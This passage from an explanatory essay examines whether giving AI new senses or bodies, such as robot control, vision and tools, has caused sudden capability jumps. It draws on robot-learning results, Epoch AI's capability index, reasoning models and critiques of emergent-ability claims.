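A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and an instruction, and puts out commands for a robot's motors. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, worked with one called π0.5, from the American company Physical Intelligence. When a user tells it to tidy a spice rack, it goes through a loop:

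1. The robot's cameras take pictures, which enter the model together with the instruction.
2. The model writes down a small next step, such as "pick up the spice bottle".
3. From the pictures and that step, it works out a short stretch of movement. Each moment of the movement consists of 16 numbers: six for the position and angle of each hand, one for how far each gripper opens, and two for the wheeled base.
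4. The robot makes the movement, the cameras take new pictures, and the loop repeats.

A model can output movement in either of two forms. With discrete tokens, developers divide the range of each number that describes the movement into steps and treat each step as a word. If a hand can move up to 10 centimetres either way, 256 steps place it to within a millimetre. The model can then predict movement exactly as it predicts text, but sixteen numbers, updated 100 times a second, require 1,600 tokens per second of movement unless developers compress them.

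The alternative to tokens is a continuous trajectory. A small extra network starts from random numbers and adjusts them over several rounds until they form a plausible movement. π0.5 trains on both tokens and continuous trajectories. Figure, an American humanoid robot company, chose continuous output because tokens scale badly to a body with many joints, according to Figure's *Helix*.

Most of these models learn by imitation. A person steers a robot through a task by remote control, and the model learns to predict the person's movements. An hour of data therefore takes an hour of somebody's time and usually a robot. Language models could start from trillions of words that people had already put online, but robots have no such supply, as Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026) points out.

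Some developers get around the shortage by recording people instead of robots. The start-up Generalist had 270,000 hours of recordings by November 2025, according to its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, and over half a million by April 2026. That is about 57 years of continuous activity, recorded from people using wearable devices. Figure's collection, Index, grows by about 35 minutes of recordings every second, according to the Chinese outlet 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. That is roughly 50,000 hours a day. Data may not stay scarce for long, although recordings of people differ from recordings of robots.

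### What robots gained from language and pictures

Knowledge from the web gave robot control one of its largest early gains. In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) took models that had already learned from online pictures and text and trained them to write robot movements as strings of numbers. The robot data came from 13 robots in an office kitchen over 17 months. On tasks with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds or surroundings, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for its predecessor, RT-1. The two did about equally well on familiar tasks.

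The robot learned what things were from the web data, but its motions stayed within what the kitchen robots had already done. For example, it could push a drinks can towards a photograph of a named celebrity, although no demonstration had involved one. A version of the model trained only on the robot data did very badly.

Without an earlier series of scores for comparison, we can't tell whether the 30-point rise between two models that appeared seven months apart was a sudden jump, though it looks like one. The rise also came from general knowledge improving the robot's performance. The argument from evolution depends on the opposite effect, in which having a body improves general knowledge, and that did not happen here.

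*Open X-Embodiment* (2023) describes a dataset of more than a million recorded robot movements, which researchers from 21 institutions pooled from 22 types of robot. Training RT-2 on this dataset roughly tripled its success at skills that were missing from its own robot's data but present in another robot's. The training made almost no difference to how well RT-2 handled unfamiliar objects, which it had already learned to recognise from the web data.

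Later work has extended both kinds of transfer. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) describes generalisation, the ability to do even a simple task in a new place, as a bigger challenge than agility. A later model, π0.7, folded clothes with two industrial arms although its training examples of folding came only from much smaller arms, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026). It had trained on the industrial arms for other tasks, so only the combination of arms and task was new.

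Google DeepMind has moved towards controlling a robot's whole body. In July, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced that one model could control a humanoid "from feet to fingertips". Constantin (2026) judged in *Google DeepMind’s Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* that dexterity still lagged. The next version, presented in November in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026), focused on dexterity, reliability and safety.

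The head start from language may be temporary. Generalist calls vision-language training "a helpful crutch" as long as robot data are scarce, and it trained its GEN-1 model from scratch on physical recordings. Figure did the same with its September 2026 model, Helix 2.5, although its predecessor, Helix 02, started from a vision-language model. If models trained from scratch perform as well as those built on vision-language models, then web knowledge was a substitute for missing robot data, and a developer can gain that benefit only once.

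### Does having a body help with anything else?

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether learning to move a robot makes a model better at tasks that need no body. The experiment would be straightforward but expensive. Researchers could adapt Wu and colleagues' comparison of real and blank pictures by giving one copy of a model real motor commands and another copy meaningless fillers.

Language models can already answer expert-level questions in dozens of subjects without ever having moved anything. The developer Generalist nevertheless argues that "all the knowledge on Wikipedia" will make sense to a machine only once it has experience of the physical world. Motor data might still improve a model's grasp of force, balance or friction, which people rarely describe in detail. But until somebody compares models trained with and without motor data, any forecast that bodies will make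 AI more capable in general relies on a guess.

### A threshold drawn through three models

Two companies have reported something closer to a sudden change within robot control itself. In November 2025, Generalist announced a "phase transition": its model with 1 billion parameters stopped benefiting from more data early on, while its models with 6 billion and 7 billion continued to improve. It measured each model's error in predicting the next movement in one long task that it had kept out of the training data.

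Those were the only three sizes on the graph, and two of them are nearly the same. A perfectly smooth formula could produce a similar picture. Suppose that the error depends on the number of parameters in billions, N, and the amount of data, D, like this:

error = 10 ÷ √N + 10 ÷ √D

| Parameters | D = 1 | D = 10 | D = 100 | D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20.0 | 13.2 | 11.0 | 10.3 |
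| 3 billion | 15.8 | 8.9 | 6.8 | 6.1 |
| 6 billion | 14.1 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 4.4 |
| 7 billion | 13.8 | 6.9 | 4.8 | 4.1 |

The last tenfold increase in data lowers the smallest model's error by 6% and the largest model's by 14%. The 3-billion-parameter model, a size missing from Generalist's graph, falls in between. The formula has no threshold, although on a graph the small model would seem to have stopped learning.

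A real threshold could still exist. Generalist compares its small model's behaviour to ossification, an effect known from language models, in which a model loses some of its ability to learn from new training. Ossification would be worse than the gentle levelling-off in the table. Testing two or three more model sizes between 1 billion and 6 billion parameters would probably show whether there is a threshold.

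Generalist's results on the amount of data were smooth. It trained large models on different amounts of data, adapted them to 16 sets of tasks, and found that the remaining error followed a power law:

L(D) = (D_c ÷ D)^α

L is the error, D is the amount of data, and D_c and α are constants for the task. Each doubling of the data cuts the error by the same percentage, so the error doesn't drop suddenly at any particular amount of data.

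### When watching people starts to help

Kareer and colleagues at Physical Intelligence and the Georgia Institute of Technology made the second threshold claim, which has more data behind it than the first. They asked whether a robot could learn something from recordings of people that was missing from its robot training data. People wearing cameras on their heads and wrists recorded 14 hours of four tasks, and software tracked their hand movements. The researchers trained π0.5 on an even mixture of these recordings and the most similar robot data.

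| Task | What only the human recordings showed | Robot data only | With human recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | an unfamiliar kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | an unfamiliar home | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | new objects, such as kitchen tools | 53% | 63% |
| Packing eggs | sorting them by colour | 57% | 78% |

The first two scores count fully successful attempts, and the others count correctly placed objects or eggs. The average score over the four tasks rose from 42% to 66%, a factor of about 1.6, though Kareer and colleagues describe the improvement as nearly double.

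Kareer and colleagues repeated the experiment with six levels of earlier robot training to find out what made this possible. One model had no such training, four had trained on 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the available variety of scenes and tasks, and the last had also trained on many other types of robot. The human recordings did not help the models at the two lowest levels, but clearly helped those at 75% and above. They conclude that the ability to learn from people emerges past "a critical threshold".

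Six levels are better evidence than three sizes, but a smooth curve that bends upwards would fit the results about as well as a step. On the dresser task, human recordings brought no benefit up to the 50% level and may have done harm. After that, the benefit grew with each level, including the last, whereas a step would have levelled off after the initial jump. The last level also added a different kind of data, so it is not quite comparable with the others.

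The models' internal representations also suggest a gradual process. Without earlier robot training, the model represented human hands and robot grippers completely separately. The two sets of representations overlapped more and more as the training became more varied.

Whatever the exact shape of the curve, the result shows that one kind of training can be useless until a model has had another kind first. Similarly, the bacteria's ability to eat citrate depended on earlier mutations. The result also suggests how progress could plausibly speed up later. Recordings of people are far easier to collect than remote-controlled robot data, so a model that can learn from them has much more data available. Human recordings worked almost as well as a similar amount of data from the robot itself for the eggs and the dresser, but they were clearly worse for clearing the table.

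The progress leading up to another apparently sudden ability is better documented. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, reports that a robot could copy a new task after a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, with no further training. It succeeded 59% of the time, averaged over ten short tasks such as opening a jar, and 83% of the time after ten small training updates on five minutes of data.

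Generalist had not trained the model to learn this way and was surprised that it could. But during the eight months of training, the number of updates the model needed to learn a new task had fallen from hundreds to tens to one, so anyone tracking that number would have expected it to reach zero. The ability would have seemed to appear suddenly in a test that checked only whether the model could learn with no updates.

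### Thirty unfamiliar homes

In September 2026 Figure tested Helix 2.5 in 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Its robots had to tidy a living room, make a bed and fold towels. They succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%, according to *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿.

A tidying attempt counted as a success only if the robot put away all 13 to 15 toys without a person intervening for safety, according to 腾讯科技. The robots had never been in these homes or trained on these particular toys, towels and sheets, but they had practised the same three chores elsewhere.

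The surge from 9% to 56% that 腾讯科技 described is a difference between two models, not progress over time. Figure trained the model that scored 9% without the Index recordings, as Salvador reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026). Both models learned from the same examples of the three chores, so the comparison is good evidence that recordings of people help robots. It is a poor measure of how far Helix 2.5 was ahead of earlier robots.

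All-or-nothing scoring also makes the difference look more dramatic. If a robot has to put away 14 toys and handles each one independently, a success rate of 84% per toy gives about a 9% chance of clearing the whole room, and 96% per toy gives about 56%. The fourfold reduction in errors is a big improvement, but the robot could already put away most of the toys at the lower rate.

The fairer comparison is with Figure's previous model, Helix 02, which needed data from the place where it was going to work. Helix 2.5 matched its success rate in 30 unfamiliar homes with half as much task-specific data, which is a real gain in generalisation. Some of Figure's peers say the model does not generalise at all, according to the headline of 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026). That claim is hard to reconcile with the results in the 30 homes, though three rehearsed chores do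 not amount to housework in general. Figure also found that success rose predictably with the amount of Index data, which looks more like gradual improvement than a sudden jump.

The robots were still slow. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes a video in which one of them took over five minutes to fold four towels. That is more than 75 seconds per towel, far longer than most people need.

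### Two hundred boxes in a row

Robots do much better when they repeat one job in one place. Generalist's April 2026 results compare GEN-1 with GEN-0, from five months earlier, and with a model that had no prior training on physical recordings.

| Task | No earlier training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
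| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

Averaged over the tasks that Generalist compared, the failure rate fell from 36% to 1% in five months. At a steady rate of decline, failures would have halved about once a month. This is the strongest candidate for a jump in robot control, but two models are too few to establish a trend, so we can't tell whether the drop was faster than one. The newer model, GEN-1, had more data, more compute, practice by trial and error, and better software around the model. The improvement did not come from a new sense or limb. Generalist also says that some tasks it tried did not reach 99% success.

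GEN-1 folded a box in about 12 seconds, compared with about 34 for the best earlier models, and it could work faster than the people who demonstrated the task. It folded more than 200 boxes and packed more than 1,800 blocks in a row without human help. A robot that succeeded 99% of the time on each attempt and couldn't correct itself would get through 200 boxes only about 13% of the time and would almost never get through 1,800 blocks. So either GEN-1 is much more than 99% reliable at packing blocks, or it often notices and fixes its slips. Generalist reports that it recovers from slips, for example by putting down a badly held washer and picking it up again.

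Whether a 99% success rate is good enough depends on the job. At 12 seconds a box, a robot folds 300 an hour and spoils about three. That could be acceptable on a packing line with a person nearby, but dropping one plate in every hundred would be unacceptable in most kitchens.

The number of humanoids doing paid work with such models still seems small. Sacra, an investment research firm, counts 40 of Figure's newest robots at the car factory where an earlier Figure robot helped build more than 30,000 BMWs. The models also still need separate training for most new jobs. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a service that lets companies use its latest models, but customers upload data from their own robots and adapt the model to their task.

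In February 2026 Physical Intelligence predicted that general-purpose models would enable "a Cambrian explosion of robotics applications". That may well happen, since one model that works on many robots makes each new application cheaper. But applications could multiply because of falling costs as much as because of better robots. Manipulation has no shared test that developers have used for years, comparable to the Tesla driving data that METR tracked. Without one, it is almost impossible to check whether robots' ability has suddenly expanded.

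### More data, or a missing sense?

Optimists think that robots now mainly need more data. Figure writes in *Introducing Index* that "Generalization is a Data Problem". On this view, a capable general model needs only a body and enough examples. The results from RT-2 to Helix 2.5 support this, because each large addition of data brought robots closer to working in unfamiliar places. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, told journalists in March 2025 that useful humanoids were "a few-years-away problem", according to Scientific American.

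Rodney Brooks, one of the roboticists behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, disagrees. In September 2025, Brooks, in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, predicted that the first profitable use of humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. His company builds wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in the question, but his argument stands or falls on its own:

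1. Machine learning succeeded with speech, pictures and text partly because people had already worked out how to record each of them in a useful form. Telephone engineers, for example, had found out which parts of a sound a listener needs.
2. There is no comparable way to record, store and replay touch.
3. Human dexterity depends on touch. A hand has about 17,000 sensors for light pressure, around 1,000 of them in each fingertip.
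4. Training robots on video therefore leaves out information that they need, and more video will not supply it.

His most vivid evidence is a pair of films from the laboratory of the Swedish neuroscientist Roland Johansson. A woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. When she tries again with her fingertips numbed, she fumbles and drops matches, and takes four times as long. She still lights one, using sight and the feeling left in the rest of her hand, so touch may determine how quickly a robot can do a job more than whether it can do it.

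Some evidence since then favours the optimists. Brooks had pointed to his colleague Benjie Holson's list of challenges, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out and cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand. Three months later, Physical Intelligence published a post about this "Robot Olympics", reporting that an adapted version of its latest model had solved several very difficult manipulation tasks. GEN-1's work with phones and small car parts also requires fairly precise handling.

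The results from the 30 homes are weaker evidence against Brooks's argument than they seem. Holson had already noted that folding towels needs neither a sense of touch nor precision finer than a few centimetres, and picking up toys is probably no more demanding. Brooks's forecast was also about humanoids that do paid work at a profit, and success in a test does not show that a robot earns more than it costs.

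Some touch data now exist, too. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* lists fingertip sensors among the inputs used to control the robot. Brooks himself describes a glove from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that lets a person steer a robot hand while sensors on the robot hand record what it touches. But Figure collects its Index recordings from the public through a phone app, which can hardly capture what people feel with their fingers. Its robots may therefore have a sense of touch but very few examples of how to use it.

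Brooks's argument comes closest of any about robots to a testable forecast of a delayed jump, because he names the missing condition, touch data, in advance. If he is right, progress on delicate tasks should stall while developers add only video, then pick up sharply once they can record touch on a large scale. On the optimists' view, robots without touch should keep improving at tasks involving matches, buttons and shirt sleeves as the data grow. Developers could start testing these forecasts now by training two copies of a model on the same demonstrations, one with fingertip sensor readings and one without.

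## When AI has jumped ahead of its trend, was a new modality the cause?

Matched pairs of models can isolate the effect of one sense. For AI as a whole, researchers can find when the best models pulled ahead of their trend, then check whether those models had just gained a sense or a way of acting. The biggest well-documented jump came with reasoning models, which had gained neither.

### What the ECI can register

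Epoch AI builds the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by estimating every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope together, from all the scores it has collected. If models A and B were both tested on an easy benchmark, and models B and C on a hard one, B's two scores show how much harder the second benchmark is. Epoch AI can then compare A with C, even though they share no benchmark.

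Epoch AI set the index's arbitrary scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A 10-point gain should mean the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. When the index launched, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon.

A model needs scores on at least four benchmarks to be placed on the index, but they can be almost any four. As a result, a model can gain a new modality without rising on the index. Say a text-only model has taken ten text benchmarks and scores 150. Its successor is exactly as good with text and can also see, so testers add two image benchmarks. If it does as well on these as other models at 150, it stays at 150. If it does worse, its score falls slightly, although it can do everything the old model could and more.

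However, the ECI would show spillover. If training on robot movements made a model better at mathematics and programming, its scores on those benchmarks would rise, and so would its ECI score. An access gain would show up only in special cases, such as when a benchmark needs the modality and testers had recorded scores near zero for older models. The ECI is therefore a reasonable test of whether sight or a body makes AI more capable in general, but it doesn't reliably show what new things AI can do.

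### Eight curves and four measures

In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a change of pace in four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon (on a logarithmic scale), an index built from several mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Any flexible curve can fit past scores closely, so the study judged curves by how well they predicted scores they had not been fitted to:

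1. Take only the scores up to some early date, which was June 2024 for the ECI.
2. Fit eight candidate curves to them. One was a single straight line, one was a line that could bend once, one was a pair of separate lines for reasoning and other models, and five curved upwards, including one that reaches infinity on a finite date.
3. Measure how far each curve's predictions for the next six months were from the real scores.
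4. Add the next score and repeat.

On the first three measures, the pair of lines gave the best predictions overall. Reasoning models started with a one-off step up and then improved two to three times as fast as other models had. The result held when Epoch AI prepared the data in other ways, including one designed to stop frequent releases from looking like fast progress.

Several of the upward curves fit nearly as well on individual measures, so the study is stronger evidence that progress sped up than of how it did. Epoch AI also sorted the models into two groups after it knew which kind had done well, which gave the pair of lines some advantage.

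In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, the line for reasoning models begins at 137.3 on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. The older line stood at about 132.6 that day, so the step was 4.7 points, or about nine months of progress at the old pace. By June 2026 the newer line had reached 162, while the older one would have been near 144 if it had continued. About a quarter of that 18-point difference came from the step, and the rest came from faster progress afterward.

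Epoch AI had earlier estimated a 90% acceleration in the ECI in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out. That estimate may still be compatible with a change in September, when the model was released. The newer trend line, extended backwards, meets the older one in about February 2024, so a method that allows the trend to bend but not to step up would put the change in early 2024 even if it really came in September.

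### Reasoning without a new sense

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning. The model writes out its working on many problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the kinds of working that led to correct answers more likely. Epoch AI notes that, within a few months of each other, developers increased this training, models began to produce written reasoning, and developers spent more compute on each answer. The word "reasoning" covers all of these changes, and the study can't separate their effects.

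None of these is a new modality. The model still takes in text and puts out text, and it doesn't use its working to act on anything outside itself. Counting the working as a new way of acting because it serves as scratch paper would stretch the term to cover almost any change in how a model produces text.

The first reasoning models had fewer modalities than the model they overtook. At launch, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini accepted only text and could not search the web. GPT-4o already accepted images and could search the web in ChatGPT. Yet o1-mini scored 136.6 on the ECI, compared with 129.1 for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

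Two of DeepSeek's models come close to a controlled comparison. The company released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 less than four weeks later. Both handle only text and share the same base model. V3 scored 133.1 and R1 scored 139.7, and the 90% ranges for the two scores don't overlap. The 6.6-point difference equals about a year of progress at the old pace. It shows that reasoning training could produce a large jump without images or tools.

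This evidence applies more to the step than to the steeper slope that followed, because by 2025 developers were also training reasoning models to search, run code and control computers. Those abilities could have kept progress fast after reasoning first sped it up.

### The test that forbids outside tools

WeirdML gives some support to that possibility. It allows a model five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. A single straight line best predicted later scores on it, with no sign of acceleration.

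This is the pattern one would expect if tools caused the faster progress elsewhere. But Epoch AI suggests a different explanation, that reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted conditions. The three measures that sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and developers have worked hardest.

The two explanations are hard to separate because developers now do much of this training with tools available. The small mathematics model that Cheng and colleagues trained only on solutions using Python became much worse when it had to work without Python. A test without tools may therefore put recent models at a disadvantage, even if tools did not speed up their general progress.

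It is also possible that progress on WeirdML did speed up and the study didn't detect it, since Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models. A pace measured over one year can be very imprecise. For example, if two ECI scores a year apart are each uncertain by 3 points, the yearly pace between them is uncertain by about 4 points, half the difference between the old pace of 6 points a year and the new one of 14.

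The small amount of data is enough to explain the result, so WeirdML is weak evidence that tools were the cause. A better and inexpensive test would be to run the same series of models on WeirdML with and without tools. If only the scores with tools accelerated, tools would be the likelier cause.

### Images, tools and mouse control on the index

As another check, the table compares the dates of six new-modality releases with Epoch AI's trend lines. The first four use the line for ordinary models, and the last two use the line for reasoning models.

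| Date | Release | What was new | ECI | Distance from trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | GPT-4, updated version | structured calls to outside software | 121.9 | 5 months behind |
| Early 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | image input, for Anthropic's models | 126.5 | 5 months behind |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | one model trained on text, images and sound | 128.8 | 3 months behind |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated version | computer control | 134.3 | 2 months ahead |
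| April 2025 | o3 | using tools in the middle of its reasoning | 147.1 | 1 month ahead |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | built-in computer control, for OpenAI's general models | 156.5 | 1–2 months behind |

All six were within the range that should contain 90% of new frontier models, according to Epoch AI's method, and four were below the trend line. GPT-5.4 Pro, a stronger version of GPT-5.4, was almost exactly on the line.

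GPT-4's long lead supports the same conclusion. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after March 2023, while the next-longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months. During GPT-4's year in the lead, OpenAI added web browsing, code execution and image input to ChatGPT, but the record on the index rose by only 0.3 points, from GPT-4's 126.2 to Claude 3 Opus's 126.5.

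GPT-4 is a poor candidate for a jump caused by vision. On OpenAI's own exams, it achieved most of its improvement over GPT-3.5 without vision. Its long lead also partly reflects how slowly competitors caught up. In the earlier version of Epoch AI's data, GPT-3.5 scored 118.6 in March 2022 and GPT-4 scored 125.8 a year later. That 7.2-point gain is only slightly more than ordinary models gained per year over the next two years, though the 90% ranges for both scores are wide.

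Six releases are too few to show whether new modalities cause jumps. Each release also changed other things, such as the training data or the size of the model, and a weak model could hide the benefit of a new modality. Releases normally scatter about 5 points either side of the older trend line, so a modality could add several months of progress without standing out in any one release. But if each new modality reliably added 5 points, these releases should average well above the line, and they average about a point below it.

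Launch dates also don't show exactly when models gained an ability. Models could use a mouse, badly, before any company offered the feature, and image input improved over years. A benefit that grew gradually would not show up as a jump at any launch date. And the index scores a model under the conditions of each benchmark, so a web browser that OpenAI added to ChatGPT could help millions of users without changing GPT-4's score.

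### Three answers for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. In the model's system card, a document of test results published with it, Anthropic used its own version of the ECI, with hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It drew one line through its earlier record-setting models and another through the latest ones. The later line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep, depending on which model Anthropic chose as the turning point. With the latest turning point, the second line rests on only two models, so that estimate is very uncertain.

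The system card for Claude Opus 4.7, from nine days later, gives a more useful figure. It puts Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above a trend that had been rising by 13.6 points a year:

5.8 ÷ 13.6 ≈ 0.43 years, or about five months

Whether Mythos Preview was ahead of trend depends on the measure. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* cites an outside estimate that puts it on trend on Epoch AI's index, though that estimate converts Anthropic's own scores to Epoch AI's scale, so it isn't an independent test. The results may differ partly because they compare the model with different groups. Todd notes that Anthropic had been behind on the index, so a model could be well ahead of Anthropic's earlier models while only catching up with the rest of the industry. OpenAI's leap in computer control a month earlier had looked much the same.

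In cybersecurity the lead was larger. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly measure how well a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released later in April, was about three months ahead.

It is less clear that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws that 21 organisations disclosed was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million of free use to organisations that searched their software, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. In curl, a heavily checked code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

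Nobody who has tried to explain the lead attributes it to a new modality. Todd considers four explanations: chance, an unusually large training run, general skills at long tasks, and AI that speeds up Anthropic's research. He finds the first two most plausible. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a larger model. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, thezvi also credits the model's size. Anthropic attributes the gains it could identify to human research but keeps the details secret, so outsiders can't check. Still, Anthropic's earlier models could already see, run code and control a computer.

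The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was only about one point above the old trend line, or less than a month ahead. This counts against a general speed-up at Anthropic, but it doesn't show that the frontier had fallen back, because Opus 4.7 was a weaker model than Mythos Preview. In July, the Claude Opus 5 system card reported that Anthropic still saw no dramatic acceleration it could attribute to AI.

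### The records of November 2026

The public index then showed a larger rise. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, five points above the previous record, set by GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted two months earlier, predicted about 168 for that date. The 6-point excess equals about five months of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year, and puts Fable 5.2 at the upper edge of the 90% range for the next record. Epoch AI re-estimates the whole scale as it adds models and benchmarks, so a comparison between September's line and November's score could be slightly off.

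Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 in June, and no model had beaten it by mid-August. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, the record rose 11.5 points in five months, about twice the usual pace. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched Fable 5.2 within days, which makes a fluke in one company's training less likely. It is too early to tell whether a faster trend has begun, because the two models came out at nearly the same time and their scores can't be used to estimate the slope after November.

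Again, the record did not come with a new sense or way of acting. Anthropic describes improvements in coding, reasoning and vision, all abilities that Fable 5.1 already had. Better vision may have contributed, since it raised the model's scores on charts, but this was an improvement to an existing sense.

Despite the jump on the index, the models also fell short of a standard that matters more to employers. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees. When graded by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two scored about the same on the index.

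### Jumps made by the scoring

The best-known claims of sudden AI progress concern abilities that seem to appear when a model reaches a certain size. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores. For example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems, but those with 13 billion or more did much better.

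Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many such jumps come from the scoring. If a sum has a five-digit answer and only a fully correct answer counts, a model's score rises from about 3% to 77% as its accuracy on each digit rises from 50% to 95%. Steady progress can therefore look like a breakthrough, as it does on ten-step computer tasks.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps can come from the way models are scored. When GPT-3 models got partial credit for nearly correct sums, the sudden rise in their scores became smooth. With more test questions, small models that had seemed to score zero turned out to do slightly better than chance. Strict enough scoring also made ordinary image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly. In a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities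 appeared under only two scoring rules, one of which required an exact match.

Wei answered that people often need exact answers, since a sum that is nearly right is still wrong. That is a good reason to use the scores to measure usefulness, but it doesn't make the underlying change sudden. Still, smooth scoring doesn't seem to remove every threshold. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found in 2024 that performance on some tasks stayed at chance until a model's loss fell below a certain level, even on continuous measures.

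Strict scoring can create a jump, and a test that is too easy can hide one. Early comparisons of Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 used cybersecurity benchmarks on which both scored near the maximum, so the models looked about equal. Harder benchmarks later showed a large gap. Some of the confusion came from testers who had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which really was close to GPT-5.5.

The ECI reduces both problems by combining many benchmarks of different difficulty and allowing for the curved relationship between capability and score. It doesn't eliminate them, because Anthropic found few benchmarks hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely. Whether the jumps in Wei and colleagues' examples were real or came from the scoring, a new modality did not cause them, because the models handled only text.

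In 2025, Rosie Zhao and colleagues added luck as a third explanation. They trained many small models of each size on simple tasks, changing only the random numbers that training starts from. On some tasks the models split into two groups, one that learned the task and one that failed. As models got larger, the share that succeeded rose gradually, but a researcher who trained only one model of each size could see a sudden breakthrough. Companies rarely train a frontier model twice from different random starts, so they can't easily tell how much of a jump between two models was luck.

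## Does the comparison with evolution support forecasts of sudden expansion?

The clearest jumps in AI so far did not come from new senses or limbs, but forecasters who compare AI to the Cambrian explosion are mostly talking about the future. Two of the best known, the roboticist Gill Pratt and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, draw on the idea, poorly supported by fossils, that sight set off the explosion.

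### Two forecasts of a Cambrian explosion

Until 2015 Pratt ran a robotics competition for DARPA, the US military's research agency. In *Is a Cambrian Explosion Coming for Robotics?*, Pratt (2015) argued that new technology was causing a similar explosion in the variety and usefulness of robots.

His reasons had little to do with senses. *Robotics someone who ran DARPA's robotics challenge looks ahead* (2015) lists the eight trends he relied on, including cheaper computing, better batteries, better manufacturing tools and faster wireless links. He expected explosive growth once two newer technologies reinforced each other. Deep learning would let robots generalise from experience, and cloud robotics would let them share that experience over the internet. If one robot learned to open a stiff drawer, thousands of others could do it too.

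Hsu's *What a Robot 'Cambrian Explosion' Means* quotes Pratt as writing that "exactly when an explosion in robotics capabilities will occur is not clear". Eleven years later, parts of his mechanism exist, since developers pool data from many robots and train them on recordings of people, but there is little sign of the explosion itself. Figure's robots still failed almost half the time at rehearsed chores in unfamiliar homes, and few humanoids do paid work.

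Li, who led the creation of the ImageNet picture collection, gives the senses a much bigger role. In her 2024 TED talk, she says sight "kicked off the Cambrian explosion" and led to intelligence. She believes a "digital Cambrian explosion" will not reach its full potential until computers and robots have spatial intelligence, which links seeing a three-dimensional scene with acting in it. She also calls trilobites the first organisms that could sense light, although light-sensing proteins are much older.

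In her November 2025 essay, *From Words to Worlds*, Li wrote that the best models handling both text and images rarely beat chance at estimating distance, orientation or size. They couldn't find their way through mazes or predict basic physics, though a video model could already solve some mazes. She proposed world models, which generate a consistent three-dimensional scene and work out how an action would change it. She expected creative tools first, then robots, and the largest scientific benefits later, but gave no dates.

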